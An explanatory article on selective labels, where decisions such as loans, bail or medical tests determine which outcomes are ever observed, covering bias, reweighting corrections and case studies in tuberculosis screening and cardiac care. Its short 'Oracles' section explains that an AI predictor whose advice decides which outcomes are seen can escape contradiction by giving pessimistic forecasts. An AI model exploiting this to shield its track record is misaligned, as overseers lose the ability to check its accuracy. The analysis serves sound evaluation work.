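# Selective labels: when decisions determine which outcomes are ever observed

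## What selective labels are

A bank that refuses a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. It has an application form for everyone who applied, but a payment history only for the loans it made. When the bank builds a statistical model to predict repayment, it can train the model only on those loans, even though it will use the model on all applicants.

A label is the recorded outcome used to train or evaluate a model, such as "repaid" or "defaulted" for a loan. Labels are selective when people can observe them only for cases that received a particular decision. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives lending, bail and hiring as typical settings. A court learns whether a defendant returns to court without committing another offence only if it releases them, and an employer sees job performance only from the people it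 hires. The same problem occurs in medicine, where doctors get a diagnosis only for the patients they test.

Institutions already rely on models built from such records. More than 60% of the US population lives in places where courts consult risk assessment tools before trial, according to a 2019 count that Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) cite in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Checking whether a new tool would do better is difficult because the data come from the decision system that people hope to improve, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

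### Notation

X is the set of recorded features of a case, such as a loan applicant's income and credit score. D is the decision, 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. Y is the outcome, 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not. O is the observation indicator, 1 if Y is observed and 0 if not.

Y needs some care where the bank refused, because there is no loan to repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows two readings: either Y exists for every applicant and stays hidden for the refused ones, or it comes into being only with acceptance. Disease in an untested patient fits the first reading, since the patient is ill or well whatever the doctor orders. A loan that nobody made fits the second. The usual way round the difficulty is to let Y mean the outcome the case would have if accepted, which the literature on causal inference calls a potential outcome. Everyone then has a Y,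 and a refusal only keeps it out of sight. (A decision can also change what the outcome is, which is a separate kind of influence.)

In lending, O equals D, but in other settings the two can differ. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, describes a hospital that lacks outcomes for patients who then received care outside its network; linking records between hospitals can recover those outcomes later. The opposite happens in automated trading, where the outcome is visible even when D is 0. Market prices remain available after a trading rule rejects a trade, and *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) uses them to measure what would have happened. The selective labels problem arises where refusing a case also hides its outcome.

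The bank wants its model to estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that an applicant with features X would repay. It can use its records to estimate P(Y = 1 | X, O = 1), the same chance among applicants whose outcome it saw. More records of the same kind make the estimate of the second quantity more precise but may leave the first as uncertain as before.

### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender's credit score puts 500 of them in band A, where 90% would repay, and 500 in band B, where 60% would. The lender accepts 90% of band A and 20% of band B, choosing at random within each band.

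| | Band A | Band B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Would repay if accepted | 450 | 300 | 750 (75%) |
| Accepted | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Accepted and repay | 405 | 60 | 465 (84.5%) |
| Refused | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 45 | 240 | 285 (63.3%) |

The lender sees 465 of 550 borrowers repay, a rate of 84.5%, but the true rate across all applicants is 75%. The observed rate is higher because Band B, the riskier band, makes up half of the applicants but only 18% of the borrowers.

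The records give the correct repayment rate within each band, 90% (405 of 450) and 60% (60 of 100), so a model that uses the band can get its individual predictions right in this example. But any average over the accepted cases is distorted, and most ways of scoring a model rely on such an average. For example, a useless model that predicts "will repay" for every applicant is right 84.5% of the time on the lender's records, but would be right only 75% of the time on all the applicants.

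The lender cannot fill in the bottom row of the table, because it does not know which rejected applicants would have repaid. This can make a measure completely uninformative. Equality of opportunity, a common test of fairness, compares groups by the share of would-be repayers whom the lender accepts. Here the share is 90% in band A and 20% in band B. Anyone who computes it from the accepted cases alone gets 100% in both bands, because everybody in that sample was accepted. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* notes that the gap measured this way is always zero.

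### Acceptance probability and overlap

The acceptance probability is the chance that a case with given recorded features receives the decision that reveals its outcome. Statisticians call it the propensity and often write it π(x). In the example it is 0.9 for band A and 0.2 for band B. A lender that knows these two numbers can work out how far its records overstate the share of band A, and can reweight the records to correct the average.

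Any such correction needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case must have an acceptance probability above zero. If the lender had accepted nobody from band B, its records would contain no outcomes for half of its applicants, and it could not estimate the 60% figure however long it waited. Very small probabilities cause a milder problem, because a few accepted cases must then represent a large group.

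Real lenders routinely violate the condition. Lending Club, a US online lender, publishes data on both the applications it declined and the loans it funded. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examines the data from 2014, when the company funded 223,102 of 1,839,397 applications. No funded borrower had a credit score below 662, but 66% of the declined applications did. The company therefore had no borrower with a comparable score to learn from for more than a million applications.

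A lender creates a hard cut-off of this sort when it accepts everyone whose predicted score clears a threshold, and retraining the model on the resulting loans can make matters worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example. All the applicants would repay, and they come in two kinds, which make up 90% and 10% of the population. The model has a single adjustable slope that can favour only the rarer kind, and any positive slope leads the lender to accept that kind alone. These borrowers all repay, so retraining pushes the slope to its maximum, which drives the predicted repayment of the other 90% as low as the model allows. If the lender had repayment records for all the applicants, retraining would push the slope to zero instead.

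If human decision-makers all refuse the same kind of case, they can leave the same gap in observed outcomes without following a formula. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for sample selection often fail under selective labels, even when the data contain every relevant fact.

### Recorded and unrecorded reasons

The lender in the example chose at random within each band. Once the band is known, acceptance gives no further information about repayment, so the accepted members of band B are a representative sample of band B. Apart from chance, whether an outcome is missing depends only on recorded information. This condition is called "missing at random" or "conditional ignorability". The first name misleads many newcomers because acceptance may depend heavily on X.

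The result changes if a loan officer interviews the band B applicants and picks the 100 who seem most reliable. The officer judges well, and 80 of the 100 repay, but the data contain no record of the interview. The acceptance probability for band B is still 0.2 and overlap still holds, but band B's repayment rate is now 80% in the records when the true rate is 60%. Among the 400 applicants the officer refused, 220 would have repaid, or 55%. Knowing the band no longer helps, because accepted and refused applicants within the band now differ in how likely they are to repay.

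The lender cannot tell from its records which situation it is in. If 80 of 100 borrowers repaid, the officer may have approved applicants at random from a band where 80% repay, or picked the better risks from a band where 60% do. Mansouri gives a starker example, a population of identical-looking people in which 25% of outcomes are visible, split evenly between zeros and ones. The same records would fit a true share of ones anywhere from 12.5%, if every hidden outcome is a zero, to 87.5%, if every hidden outcome is a one.

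Unrecorded reasons can reverse a model's ranking as well as inflate a rate, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They trained three models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) to predict which patients would go on to receive a stent or bypass. The training data came from emergency patients whose doctors had ordered cardiac catheterization, an invasive test of the coronary arteries. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. A score of 0.5 is no better than random ranking. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients, but only 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients.

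The explanation is that doctors send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for catheterization only when something else alarms them, such as symptoms or a blood test, which is information the model doesn't have. Normal-looking ECGs are therefore associated with disease more often among tested patients than in the general population. The model learns this association and wrongly applies it to untested patients.

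The drop may partly reflect a change in the outcome measured. Untested patients have no catheterization result, so the researchers scored the models on major cardiac events within 30 days instead. That change alone probably does not explain scores below chance. Models the team trained on a separate Chinese dataset to detect forms of heart attack that show up on an ECG kept scores of 0.680 to 0.709, but a model for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, fell to 0.310.

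Overlap and recorded reasons address different problems, and an analyst who wants a single number generally needs both. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows this for comparisons between algorithms and human decision-makers. If a judge acts on facts missing from the data, the paper's results narrow the answer only to a range. To get a single value, the data must record the reasons outcomes are missing, and a strict form of overlap must hold.

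### Where the idea comes from

Several fields ran into the problem before it had its present name. In medicine, researchers who measure the accuracy of a diagnostic test need to know who is ill, but the definitive check is often an operation or a biopsy that doctors reserve for patients who already look ill. The resulting error is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the classic correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an imaging test for cancer. Of 500 patients, 100 have abnormal images; 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal images, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, the imaging detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if the biopsied patients in each group are representative,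 about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal images and 50 of the 400 with normal images have cancer, and the sensitivity is 57%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the test clears, rises from 58% to 91%.

For years researchers missed the problem in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of them. A later review of 112 studies in major medical journals found the bias in 54%.

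Economists encountered the same structure in wage data. A survey records wages only for people who have jobs, and they may differ from people without jobs in ways that also affect pay. In the 1970s James Heckman addressed this with sample-selection models, which use one equation for whether a person works and another for the wage, and allow the unrecorded influences on the two to be correlated. The original version assumes that these influences follow a normal distribution, and its estimates can be misleading when that assumption is wrong.

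Lenders use the term reject inference for estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind such corrections in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. Bücker's study of a German bank suggests why. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and seen 169 defaults. An earlier team had applied a correction to these data that requires a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the bank's decision. Bücker screened all 13 characteristics on the bank's scorecard and found none that met this requirement, which is unsurprising because a bank will use whatever predicts repayment.

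The name "selective labels" comes from Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-authors, whose paper *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) asked whether machine predictions improve on human decisions in bail, health care and insurance. They were particularly worried about decisions made for unrecorded reasons, such as something a judge notices in the courtroom that never reaches the file, and they addressed this problem using differences between decision-makers.

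### Oracles

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions and does not itself act. People read its answers and decide what to do.

Scoring an oracle on observed outcomes is a flawed test of its honesty and skill when its answers help determine which outcomes are observed. In the setting that Valdrighi and colleagues study, the lender accepts an applicant only if the model's score clears a threshold, so the model determines O as well as predicting Y. The same is true of an oracle whose advice people follow. Suppose a lender asks an oracle for the chance of repayment and lends whenever the answer is at least 50%. If the oracle answers 80% for band B, the lender makes the loans, 40% of them default, and the lender can see that the forecast was wrong. If it answers 40%, the lender refuses everyone in band B, so there are no repayments to contradict the forecast and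 the oracle's track record covers only band A.

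## Does the model change the outcome, or only whether it is seen?

If the oracle predicts a 40% default rate for band B and the lender refuses everyone in it, the prediction does not make any applicant less able to repay, but the lender never learns who would have repaid. If the lender instead grants the loans but charges band B a much higher interest rate because of the prediction, some borrowers who could have managed ordinary payments will default. The prediction will then have helped cause the defaults it forecast.

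These situations need different corrections, so an analyst has to work out what a system influences before choosing one. If refusals only hide whether applicants would have repaid, the lender can estimate this from similar applicants it accepted. If the interest rate set using the forecast caused defaults, the records are accurate, but they reflect the effect of that rate. Giving them extra weight to make up for refused applicants would carry that effect into the estimates for those applicants too.

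### Two conditions

Let M be the model's output for a case, and let Y(m) and O(m) be the values that Y and O would take if the output were m and everything before it stayed the same. There are two conditions to check:

- The outcome condition: Y(m) is the same for every m. The outcome would be the same whatever the model said.
- The observation condition: P(O(m) = 1 | X) is the same for every m. The chance of observing the outcome does not depend on what the model said.

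A system that breaks the outcome condition affects the value of a label, while one that breaks the observation condition affects which labels exist. A label is a record of an outcome, so it can be missing even when the outcome occurred.

Both conditions concern what the model's output causes, which correlation does not reliably show. If a hospital records a new model's scores without showing them to doctors, patients with high scores will still be tested more often, even though the model caused none of the tests, because the abnormal heart tracings that raise the scores also lead doctors to order tests.

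In the diagram below, arrows run from causes to effects. R is the value recorded in the data, which is Y if O is 1 and blank if O is 0.

```
X ────→ M ────→ D ────→ O
│                       │
│                       ↓
└─────→ Y ────────────→ R
```

No chain of arrows leads from the model (M) to the outcome (Y), so the outcome condition holds. The observation condition fails because M affects the decision (D), which determines whether the outcome is observed (O) and enters the data. Adding an arrow from D to Y would make the outcome condition fail too, since M would then affect Y through D.

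A claim that labels are "fixed independently of the outputs" therefore requires both that the model does not change the outcome and that it does not determine whether the outcome is observed. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. In the small lending example from Valdrighi and colleagues, the model does not change whether borrowers repay, but retraining still fails because the model determines whose repayments the lender sees.

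A decision can change an outcome or only whether it is observed, and these effects are easy to merge. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a causal diagram for tools that advise human decision-makers, and treats selective labels as a problem only where the decision affects the outcome. A biopsy is a counterexample, because ordering one does not cause cancer but does determine whether the cancer is found. The diagram has no separate variable for observation, so the arrow from decision to outcome has to represent both effects. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) separates them, with one variable for the disease, another for the decision to test, and a third for the recorded result, which depends on both.

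### Four kinds of system

| | Output does not change the outcome | Output changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Output does not affect who is observed | A rain forecast that a weather service checks against its gauge every day | A forecast of which pupils will fail, which leads a school to tutor some of them before an exam that everyone sits |
| Output affects who is observed | A score that selects people for a tuberculosis test | A forecast of poor recovery from a coma, which leads doctors to withdraw life support |

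The school has no missing data, since every pupil gets a result. But a pupil whom the model expected to fail may pass because of the tutoring, and the forecast then counts as an error even if it was right about what would have happened without help. Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Coston and others showing that models trained on the observed results therefore underestimate the risk of high-risk people who respond best to help.

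The school could change its target to "would fail without tutoring". Tutoring does not change that outcome but hides it, because nobody sees how a tutored pupil would have done alone. When the definition of Y includes the decision in this way, the model affects which labels are observed instead of their values. Defining Y as repayment if the lender accepts the applicant has the same effect. This leaves a missing-data problem, for which there are methods. However, the definition works only if the model's output cannot affect the outcome in any other way, and in practice it often can.

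### Lending, bail and triage

Lending breaks the observation condition whenever a score decides who gets a loan. Whether it also breaks the outcome condition depends largely on the loan's terms. A three-year loan of $10,000 costs about $313 a month at 8% interest and $392 at 24%. A borrower who can spare $350 a month will repay at 8% and default at 24%. If the lender sets the rate from the model's score, an overly pessimistic score can cause a default that seems to confirm it. The lender could define Y as repayment of a loan at 8%, but it would then have no label for anyone it charged 24%.

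Applicants may also react to the model, and Valdrighi and colleagues describe two ways they do this. Some adjust their recorded features to win approval without becoming more likely to repay. Their outcomes don't change, but the same X now goes with a different repayment rate, so predictions based on older records become inaccurate. Others actually improve their finances, which changes their outcomes but not the link between X and Y.

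Whether a decision changes the outcome can also depend on the time horizon. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* models a lender whose decision has no immediate effect on an applicant's ability to repay, so in a single round it affects only which outcomes the lender sees. Over several rounds, the decision also changes outcomes, because it affects the applicant's finances and so their ability to repay when they next apply.

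In bail cases, a judge who has seen a risk score sets an amount, and defendants who cannot raise the money may stay in jail until trial. As Liu and colleagues point out, a jailed defendant cannot fail to appear and has little opportunity to commit another crime. Recording this as a good outcome treats an effect of detention as evidence that the defendant is reliable.

Whether detention changes the outcome or only hides it also depends largely on the target. If the target is whether a defendant would return to court if released, detention hides the outcome. Courts also often track re-arrest over two years, and fewer outcomes are missing on that measure because many detained defendants leave jail before the period ends. But detention may affect the outcomes that are recorded, since someone who lost a job or a home while in jail may be more likely to offend afterwards.

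The same tradeoff arises in medical triage. Suppose a score decides which emergency patients get a diagnostic test. The test cannot change what condition a patient had on arrival, so if the score predicts that condition, it affects only which patients have labels. A hospital could instead predict heart attacks over the next 30 days, which it can record for both tested and untested patients. But a positive test leads to treatment, which can prevent a heart attack, so the score now influences the outcome.

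### Hidden outcomes and outcomes that never happened

An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, even if nobody knows which, whereas a loan that was never made has no repayment outcome to observe. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses the same mathematics for both cases. This is reasonable for estimating averages, but the two cases differ in how those estimates can be checked.

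If outcomes are hidden, a hospital can test a random sample of the patients its doctors chose not to test and see how often its assumptions about them were wrong. It can also follow patients up or search other hospitals' records. These checks may only be possible for a limited time, because an infection can clear or worsen, and a test next year would then not show the patient's condition today.

Revealing a hidden outcome can take more than one test. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, describes a study of people who lived with a tuberculosis patient. A routine test on a single sputum sample found only 7 of the 23 cases present at the start. More intensive sampling or follow-up found tuberculosis in more than 30% of the people who had a high software score but a negative routine test.

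Claims about outcomes that never happened are harder to check than claims about outcomes that happened unseen. A bank can approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but it then learns about those applicants, not the people it refused last year. Some of the people it refused may have borrowed from another lender, but on different terms. The bank can therefore test a claim about a group, such as "60% of band B would repay", but never a claim about one particular person it refused.

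### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Researchers often fill in every missing label in a clinical dataset with a zero. Many models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, take their labels from laboratory results, so a patient without a test counts as healthy. Chang and colleagues explain that researchers do this because a model trained only on tested patients might apply only to the small fraction of patients who get tested.

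If tests are accurate, a patient has a positive label only if they have the disease and a doctor tested them. Write T = 1 for a tested patient. If testing depends only on recorded features, then

P(positive label | X) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(T = 1 | X).

The model learns the risk multiplied by the testing rate. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test 90% of one group and 30% of the other. The recorded disease rates will be 18% and 6%. If the model's inputs distinguish the groups, it will predict a risk for the second group that is a third of the first group's.

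Recording untested patients as 0 also makes it hard to tell whether a model changes the outcome or only whether it is seen. Once a score helps decide who gets tested, a low score can change a sick patient's label from 1 to 0. Because no labels are missing, the data give no sign that the score changed only whether the disease was detected, not whether the patient had it.

Chang and colleagues distinguish disparate censorship, in which doctors test one group more often than another, from undertesting, in which they test one group less often at the same level of risk. Disparate censorship may be appropriate if the groups differ in risk. Undertesting can occur even when the overall testing rates are equal. The team proves that neither pattern makes a model rank patients better in one group than in the other, provided the groups have the same mix of features and the same link between features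 and disease. This offers limited reassurance, because the model could still rank both groups badly and Chang and colleagues consider such similar groups unlikely in practice.

### Predicting heart disease from ECGs

Selection reversed some of the rankings of Schubert and colleagues' models, even though they did not record missing outcomes as zeros. Their emergency department data covered 2,437 visits in which patients had cardiac catheterization within 10 days, and 65,854 in which patients had neither catheterization nor a stress test. Of the catheterized group, 32.7% received a stent or bypass.

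Doctors had made all these testing decisions without the models, so the models broke neither condition. The data were still selective, because those decisions determined who was in the sample. If a hospital used one of the models to choose patients for catheterization, that model would break the observation condition.

The study gives a formula for the reversal. It divides heart disease into a part that shows on an ECG and a part that does not. For patients with a given ECG, let a be the chance that doctors test someone who has the invisible kind, and b the chance that they test someone who does not. Then:

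- among tested patients, the odds of invisible disease are the population odds multiplied by a/b;
- among untested patients, they are the population odds multiplied by (1 − a)/(1 − b).

Suppose 5% of patients have invisible disease, whatever their ECG looks like. When the ECG looks normal, doctors test 60% of those who have the disease, because of their other symptoms, and 2% of the rest. Then 61% of the tested patients with normal ECGs have invisible disease, compared with only 2% of the untested ones. When the ECG looks abnormal, doctors test most people anyway, say 90% of those with invisible disease and 60% of the rest, so only 7% of the tested patients have it. Even if another 30% of these tested patients have disease that does show on the ECG, their total is about 37%. A model trained on tested patients would therefore predict a higher risk of disease for a normal ECG than for an abnormal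 one, which is correct for tested patients but wrong for everyone else.

The reversal occurs even without estimation error. In a simulation where invisible disease made up 70% of cases, Schubert and colleagues calculated the ideal score for tested patients from the known probabilities. Under fully targeted testing, the score's AUROC among untested patients was 0.38.

The real data show the same pattern. The team applied its models from the Chinese dataset to the untested emergency patients. With a model trained to detect blocked arteries, the rate of major cardiac events rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of scores to 30.5% in the highest. With the model trained on unstable angina, the rate fell from 34.3% to 5.7%.

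### Tuberculosis screening

Laboratory tests for tuberculosis are expensive, so surveys usually reserve them for people with symptoms or an abnormal chest X-ray. *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation in tuberculosis diagnostic algorithms* (Vanobberghen, Keter and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed Lesotho's 2019 national survey to choose a cut-off for CAD4TB, a program that scores X-rays from 0 to 100. Of 17,070 participants, 5,893 qualified for a sputum test. The survey established the status of 5,214 of these, of whom 142 had tuberculosis. The status of the other 11,856 participants was unknown: 11,177 did not qualify for the test, and 679 qualified but had no conclusive result.

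The team tried six ways of handling the unknown cases. "Impute" here means estimating a missing result from a person's other data. The last two columns show how the software performs with a cut-off of 13.

| People with unknown status | Estimated prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all of them out | 2.7% | 90.1% | 55.4% |
| Count all of them as negative | 0.83% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
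| Count the unqualified as negative, leave out the rest | 0.87% | 90.1% | 74.9% |
| Count the unqualified as negative, impute the rest | 0.89% | 89.7% | 74.2% |
| Impute all of them | 1.1% | 79.2% | 74.3% |
| Impute all of them, treating every test as fallible | 1.2% | 83.2% | 74.9% |

The first two rows contain the same 142 cases, which are 2.72% of 5,214 and 0.83% of 17,070. Sensitivity is the same in both rows because it depends only on the known cases. Specificity rises by almost 19 points because thousands of people with low scores now count as healthy. The World Health Organization asks for more than 90% sensitivity and preferably more than 70% specificity, so whether the software appears to meet the specificity target depends on how untested people are counted.

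Vanobberghen and colleagues conclude that counting untested people as negative works well in this setting, and the result is close to their own best estimate of 0.97%. But that estimate depends on the assumption that X-rays detect the same share of cases in people without symptoms as in people with them. There is little direct evidence about the 11,177 people who did not qualify. For unknown reasons, 128 of them had sputum results anyway, and none had tuberculosis. Even if those 128 were a random sample, finding no cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence. A rate of 2.3% would mean roughly 260 missed cases, more than the survey found.

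In Lesotho, people's symptoms and clinicians' readings of the X-rays largely decided who qualified, but in a screening programme in rural South Africa, the software had a direct role. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (2021) reports that the programme screened 9,914 people and confirmed 99 cases. Of those, 78.8% had no symptoms and took a sputum test only because of their CAD4TB score. About 78 of the 99 positive labels therefore exist because of the model's output, although the model did not cause anyone's tuberculosis. The programme also used cut-offs of 25 and 60 at different times, so a person with no symptoms and a score of 40 would qualify for a test in one period but not in the other.

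*Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* (Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 9,869 of these participants, of whom 4,942 had a sputum test. Counting the rest as negative gave a prevalence of 0.7%, and two models that estimated the missing results gave 0.7% and 0.9%. The paper's simulations also supported counting untested people as negative when the true prevalence is below 3%. But the simulations assumed a prevalence of 0.1% among people who did not qualify, so they show that the method works if nearly all such people are healthy but don't test whether that is true.

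Chen and colleagues argue that programmes that rarely test people with low scores cannot establish that a low score is safe. They describe a programme in the Philippines that examined the effect of raising its software's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68. The estimated share of laboratory tests saved rose from 24.9% to 41.9%, and the estimated share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. Most people below the cut-off had no laboratory test, so nobody knows the real number of missed cases. Chen and colleagues recommend that programmes validating such software test everyone, or at least a random sample of those who score below the cut-off.

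### Prognosis after cardiac arrest

Many people who survive a cardiac arrest reach hospital in a coma, and their doctors and families have to decide whether to continue life support. If they stop because of a forecast of poor recovery, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. The forecast has changed one outcome, survival, and made another, recovery under continued treatment, impossible to observe.

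*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 such patients treated at one centre between 2010 and 2022. Usable outcomes were available for 1,068, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. The other 1,429 (57%) had no usable outcome because doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, or because an event such as organ failure or a second arrest had intervened. Some of these outcomes would therefore have been missing whatever the forecast.

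The recovery rate is 68% if the analysis leaves out the 1,429 patients and 29% if it counts them as failures. Counting unknown cases as negative was defensible in Lesotho, because most people went untested for lack of any sign of illness, and not testing them did not change whether they were ill. In cardiac arrest, however, stopping treatment causes the patient's death, which then appears to justify the decision. Shen and colleagues warn that models trained on such labels largely learn when doctors stopped treatment. If a hospital stopped treatment because of such a model's forecasts, the resulting deaths would keep making the forecasts look correct.

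Testing a model on patients with known outcomes does not reveal the problem. Shen and colleagues compared two neural networks that had almost the same AUROC on those patients, 0.882 and 0.884. For each of the remaining patients, three to five experts had estimated the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. One network's predictions differed from the experts' mean estimate by an average of 41 percentage points, and the other's by 5.

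The second network, which was trained on the experts' estimates, gave much worse probabilities for patients with known outcomes, with an average squared error of 0.407 against 0.116 for the first. Agreement with experts also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If doctors in general are too pessimistic about certain patients, the experts may share the error that led to treatment being withdrawn.

### Questions for an auditor

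An auditor can often classify a system from its documentation and records by asking five questions.

1. What is the target, and under which decision? The auditor should be able to complete the sentence "Y is what would happen if ...". If the period for measuring the outcome extends beyond the decision, the decision may have affected the outcome.

2. Does every label come from a measurement? Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, advise reviewers to ask whether a negative label could mean that nobody did a test. The auditor can count the negative labels that have no test behind them, and check whether groups with fewer tests also have fewer positive labels.

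3. Does the output affect who is observed? A graph of the observation rate against the score helps here. A smooth rise proves little, because human decision-makers may be responding to the same features as the model. A jump at the cut-off is stronger evidence, and so is a change on the day staff first saw the scores.

4. Does the output affect the outcome? The auditor can look for the same jumps in the outcome itself, but needs an outcome that is available for everyone, such as deaths in a national register. Among observed cases alone, the rate can jump even though nobody's outcome has changed. When a tuberculosis programme lowers its cut-off, for instance, it tests more low-risk people, and the share of positive results will usually fall. If there is no complete register, showing staff the score for a random half of cases and following up both halves would settle the matter.

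5. Could anyone still find the missing outcomes? Later tests, linked records and follow-up visits suggest that the outcomes are hidden, and in that case the auditor should ask for a random sample of them. If the outcomes never happened, the best evidence will come from times or places where the organization made the opposite decision about similar cases.

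## Reweighting the outcomes that were observed

The lender in the running example can reweight its records using its acceptance probabilities, 0.9 for band A and 0.2 for band B. Each band B borrower stands for 1/0.2 = 5 band B applicants, so the lender counts that borrower five times. Each band A borrower stands for 1/0.9 band A applicants, so the lender counts that borrower about 1.11 times.

This is a simple case of off-policy correction, which uses outcomes gathered under one decision rule to estimate how another rule or model would perform.

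### Inverse-probability weighting

Inverse-probability weighting counts each observed outcome in proportion to one over the probability that it was observed. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) traces the method to survey sampling, where Horvitz and Thompson introduced it in 1952. For n cases, the estimate of the average outcome is

(1/n) × Σ Oᵢ Yᵢ / π(Xᵢ).

Refused applicants add nothing to the sum because their O is 0, but they still count towards n. In the example, the 405 repayers in band A contribute 405/0.9 = 450 and the 60 in band B contribute 60/0.2 = 300. The sum is 750, and dividing it by the 1,000 applicants gives the true rate of 75%.

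The same weights correct a model's score. The lender replaces Y with whatever it wants to average, such as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The model that predicts "will repay" for everyone was right for 84.5% of borrowers, but its weighted accuracy is 75%.

The lender can also evaluate a decision rule it has never used. Suppose it considers accepting all of band A and 60% of band B. It multiplies each weight by the new rule's acceptance probability and estimates 405 × 1/0.9 + 60 × 0.6/0.2 = 630 repaid loans. The lender would make 500 + 300 = 800 loans under the new rule, so about 79% of them would be repaid.

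### Why the weights work

Take all the applicants with the same recorded features x. Their average contribution to the estimate is

E[O × Y / π(x) | X = x]
= P(O = 1 | X = x) × P(Y = 1 | X = x) / π(x)
= P(Y = 1 | X = x).

The first step writes the probability of being accepted and repaying as a product of two probabilities. This is valid only if acceptance gives no further information about repayment once x is known, so no relevant information can go unrecorded. In the second step, π(x) cancels only if the lender has the correct value and it is above zero. Averaging the result over all applicants gives P(Y = 1), the overall repayment rate.

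If unrecorded information affects both acceptance and repayment, the first step fails. When the loan officer interviewed band B applicants and picked 100, 80 of them repaid, but the acceptance probability was still 0.2. The formula gives 405/0.9 + 80/0.2 = 850, or 85%. That is closer to the true rate than the raw 88%, but still 10 points too high. The weights restore band B to its proper share of the applicants, but the accepted borrowers repay more often than band B applicants would as a whole.

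If the lender never accepts anyone from band B, the second step fails because the weight would be 1/0. Software may not report an error, since it adds up only the accepted cases, which are all in band A. Dividing the weighted total of 450 by the 1,000 applicants gives a repayment rate of 45%, while dividing it by the sum of the weights, 500, gives 90%. Neither figure estimates the rate for all applicants. The lender can report a rate for band A alone or calculate bounds for the whole population.

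### Verification samples in medicine

Researchers who check a medical test or algorithm often choose which patients to verify, so they know each patient's probability of being verified. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that searches health records for patients with a particular disease. In the paper's example, the algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers then read the full charts of 50 flagged patients and 50 of the others.

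| | Charts reviewed | Disease found | Probability of review | Weight | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 of 100 | 49 | 0.5 | 2 | 98 |
| Not flagged | 50 of 1,000 | 3 | 0.05 | 20 | 60 |

Among the reviewed patients, the algorithm found 49 of 52 cases, a sensitivity of 94%. Weighting changed the counts to 98 of 158, which lowered the estimated sensitivity to 62%. Specificity rose only slightly, from 97.9% to 99.8%.

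This is the Begg-Greenes correction for verification bias. It is usually written in terms of the disease rate among people with positive and negative results:

sensitivity = P(T+) × P(Y = 1 | T+) / [P(T+) × P(Y = 1 | T+) + P(T−) × P(Y = 1 | T−)].

Here T+ and T− are the two test results, and the disease rates come from verified patients. The calculation is inverse-probability weighting with the test result as the only feature. It is valid in Bhasin and colleagues' example because the reviewers sampled at random within each group. When doctors choose whom to verify, it must also account for any symptoms that influenced them, and it fails if nobody recorded those symptoms.

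Knowing the probabilities does not make the estimate precise. The figure of 60 missed cases comes from three patients. Bhasin and colleagues give a 95% interval of 83.8% to 97.9% for the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, which corresponds to between 21 and 162 missed cases. Sensitivity could then range from about 38% to 82%, so their published interval of 55% to 68% looks much too narrow.

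### Measuring and reducing the noise

Large weights make an estimate depend on a few cases. The usual summary of this is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight on observed case i. If all the weights are equal, it is simply the number of observed cases. The lender has 450 weights of 1.11 and 100 weights of 5, which gives 1,000² / 3,056, or about 327. Its 550 labels are roughly as informative as 327 labels from applicants drawn at random. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, a study of advertising systems at Meta, divide this figure by the number of cases. A ratio near 1 means that the weights are roughly uniform, and a ratio far below 1 means that a few cases dominate.

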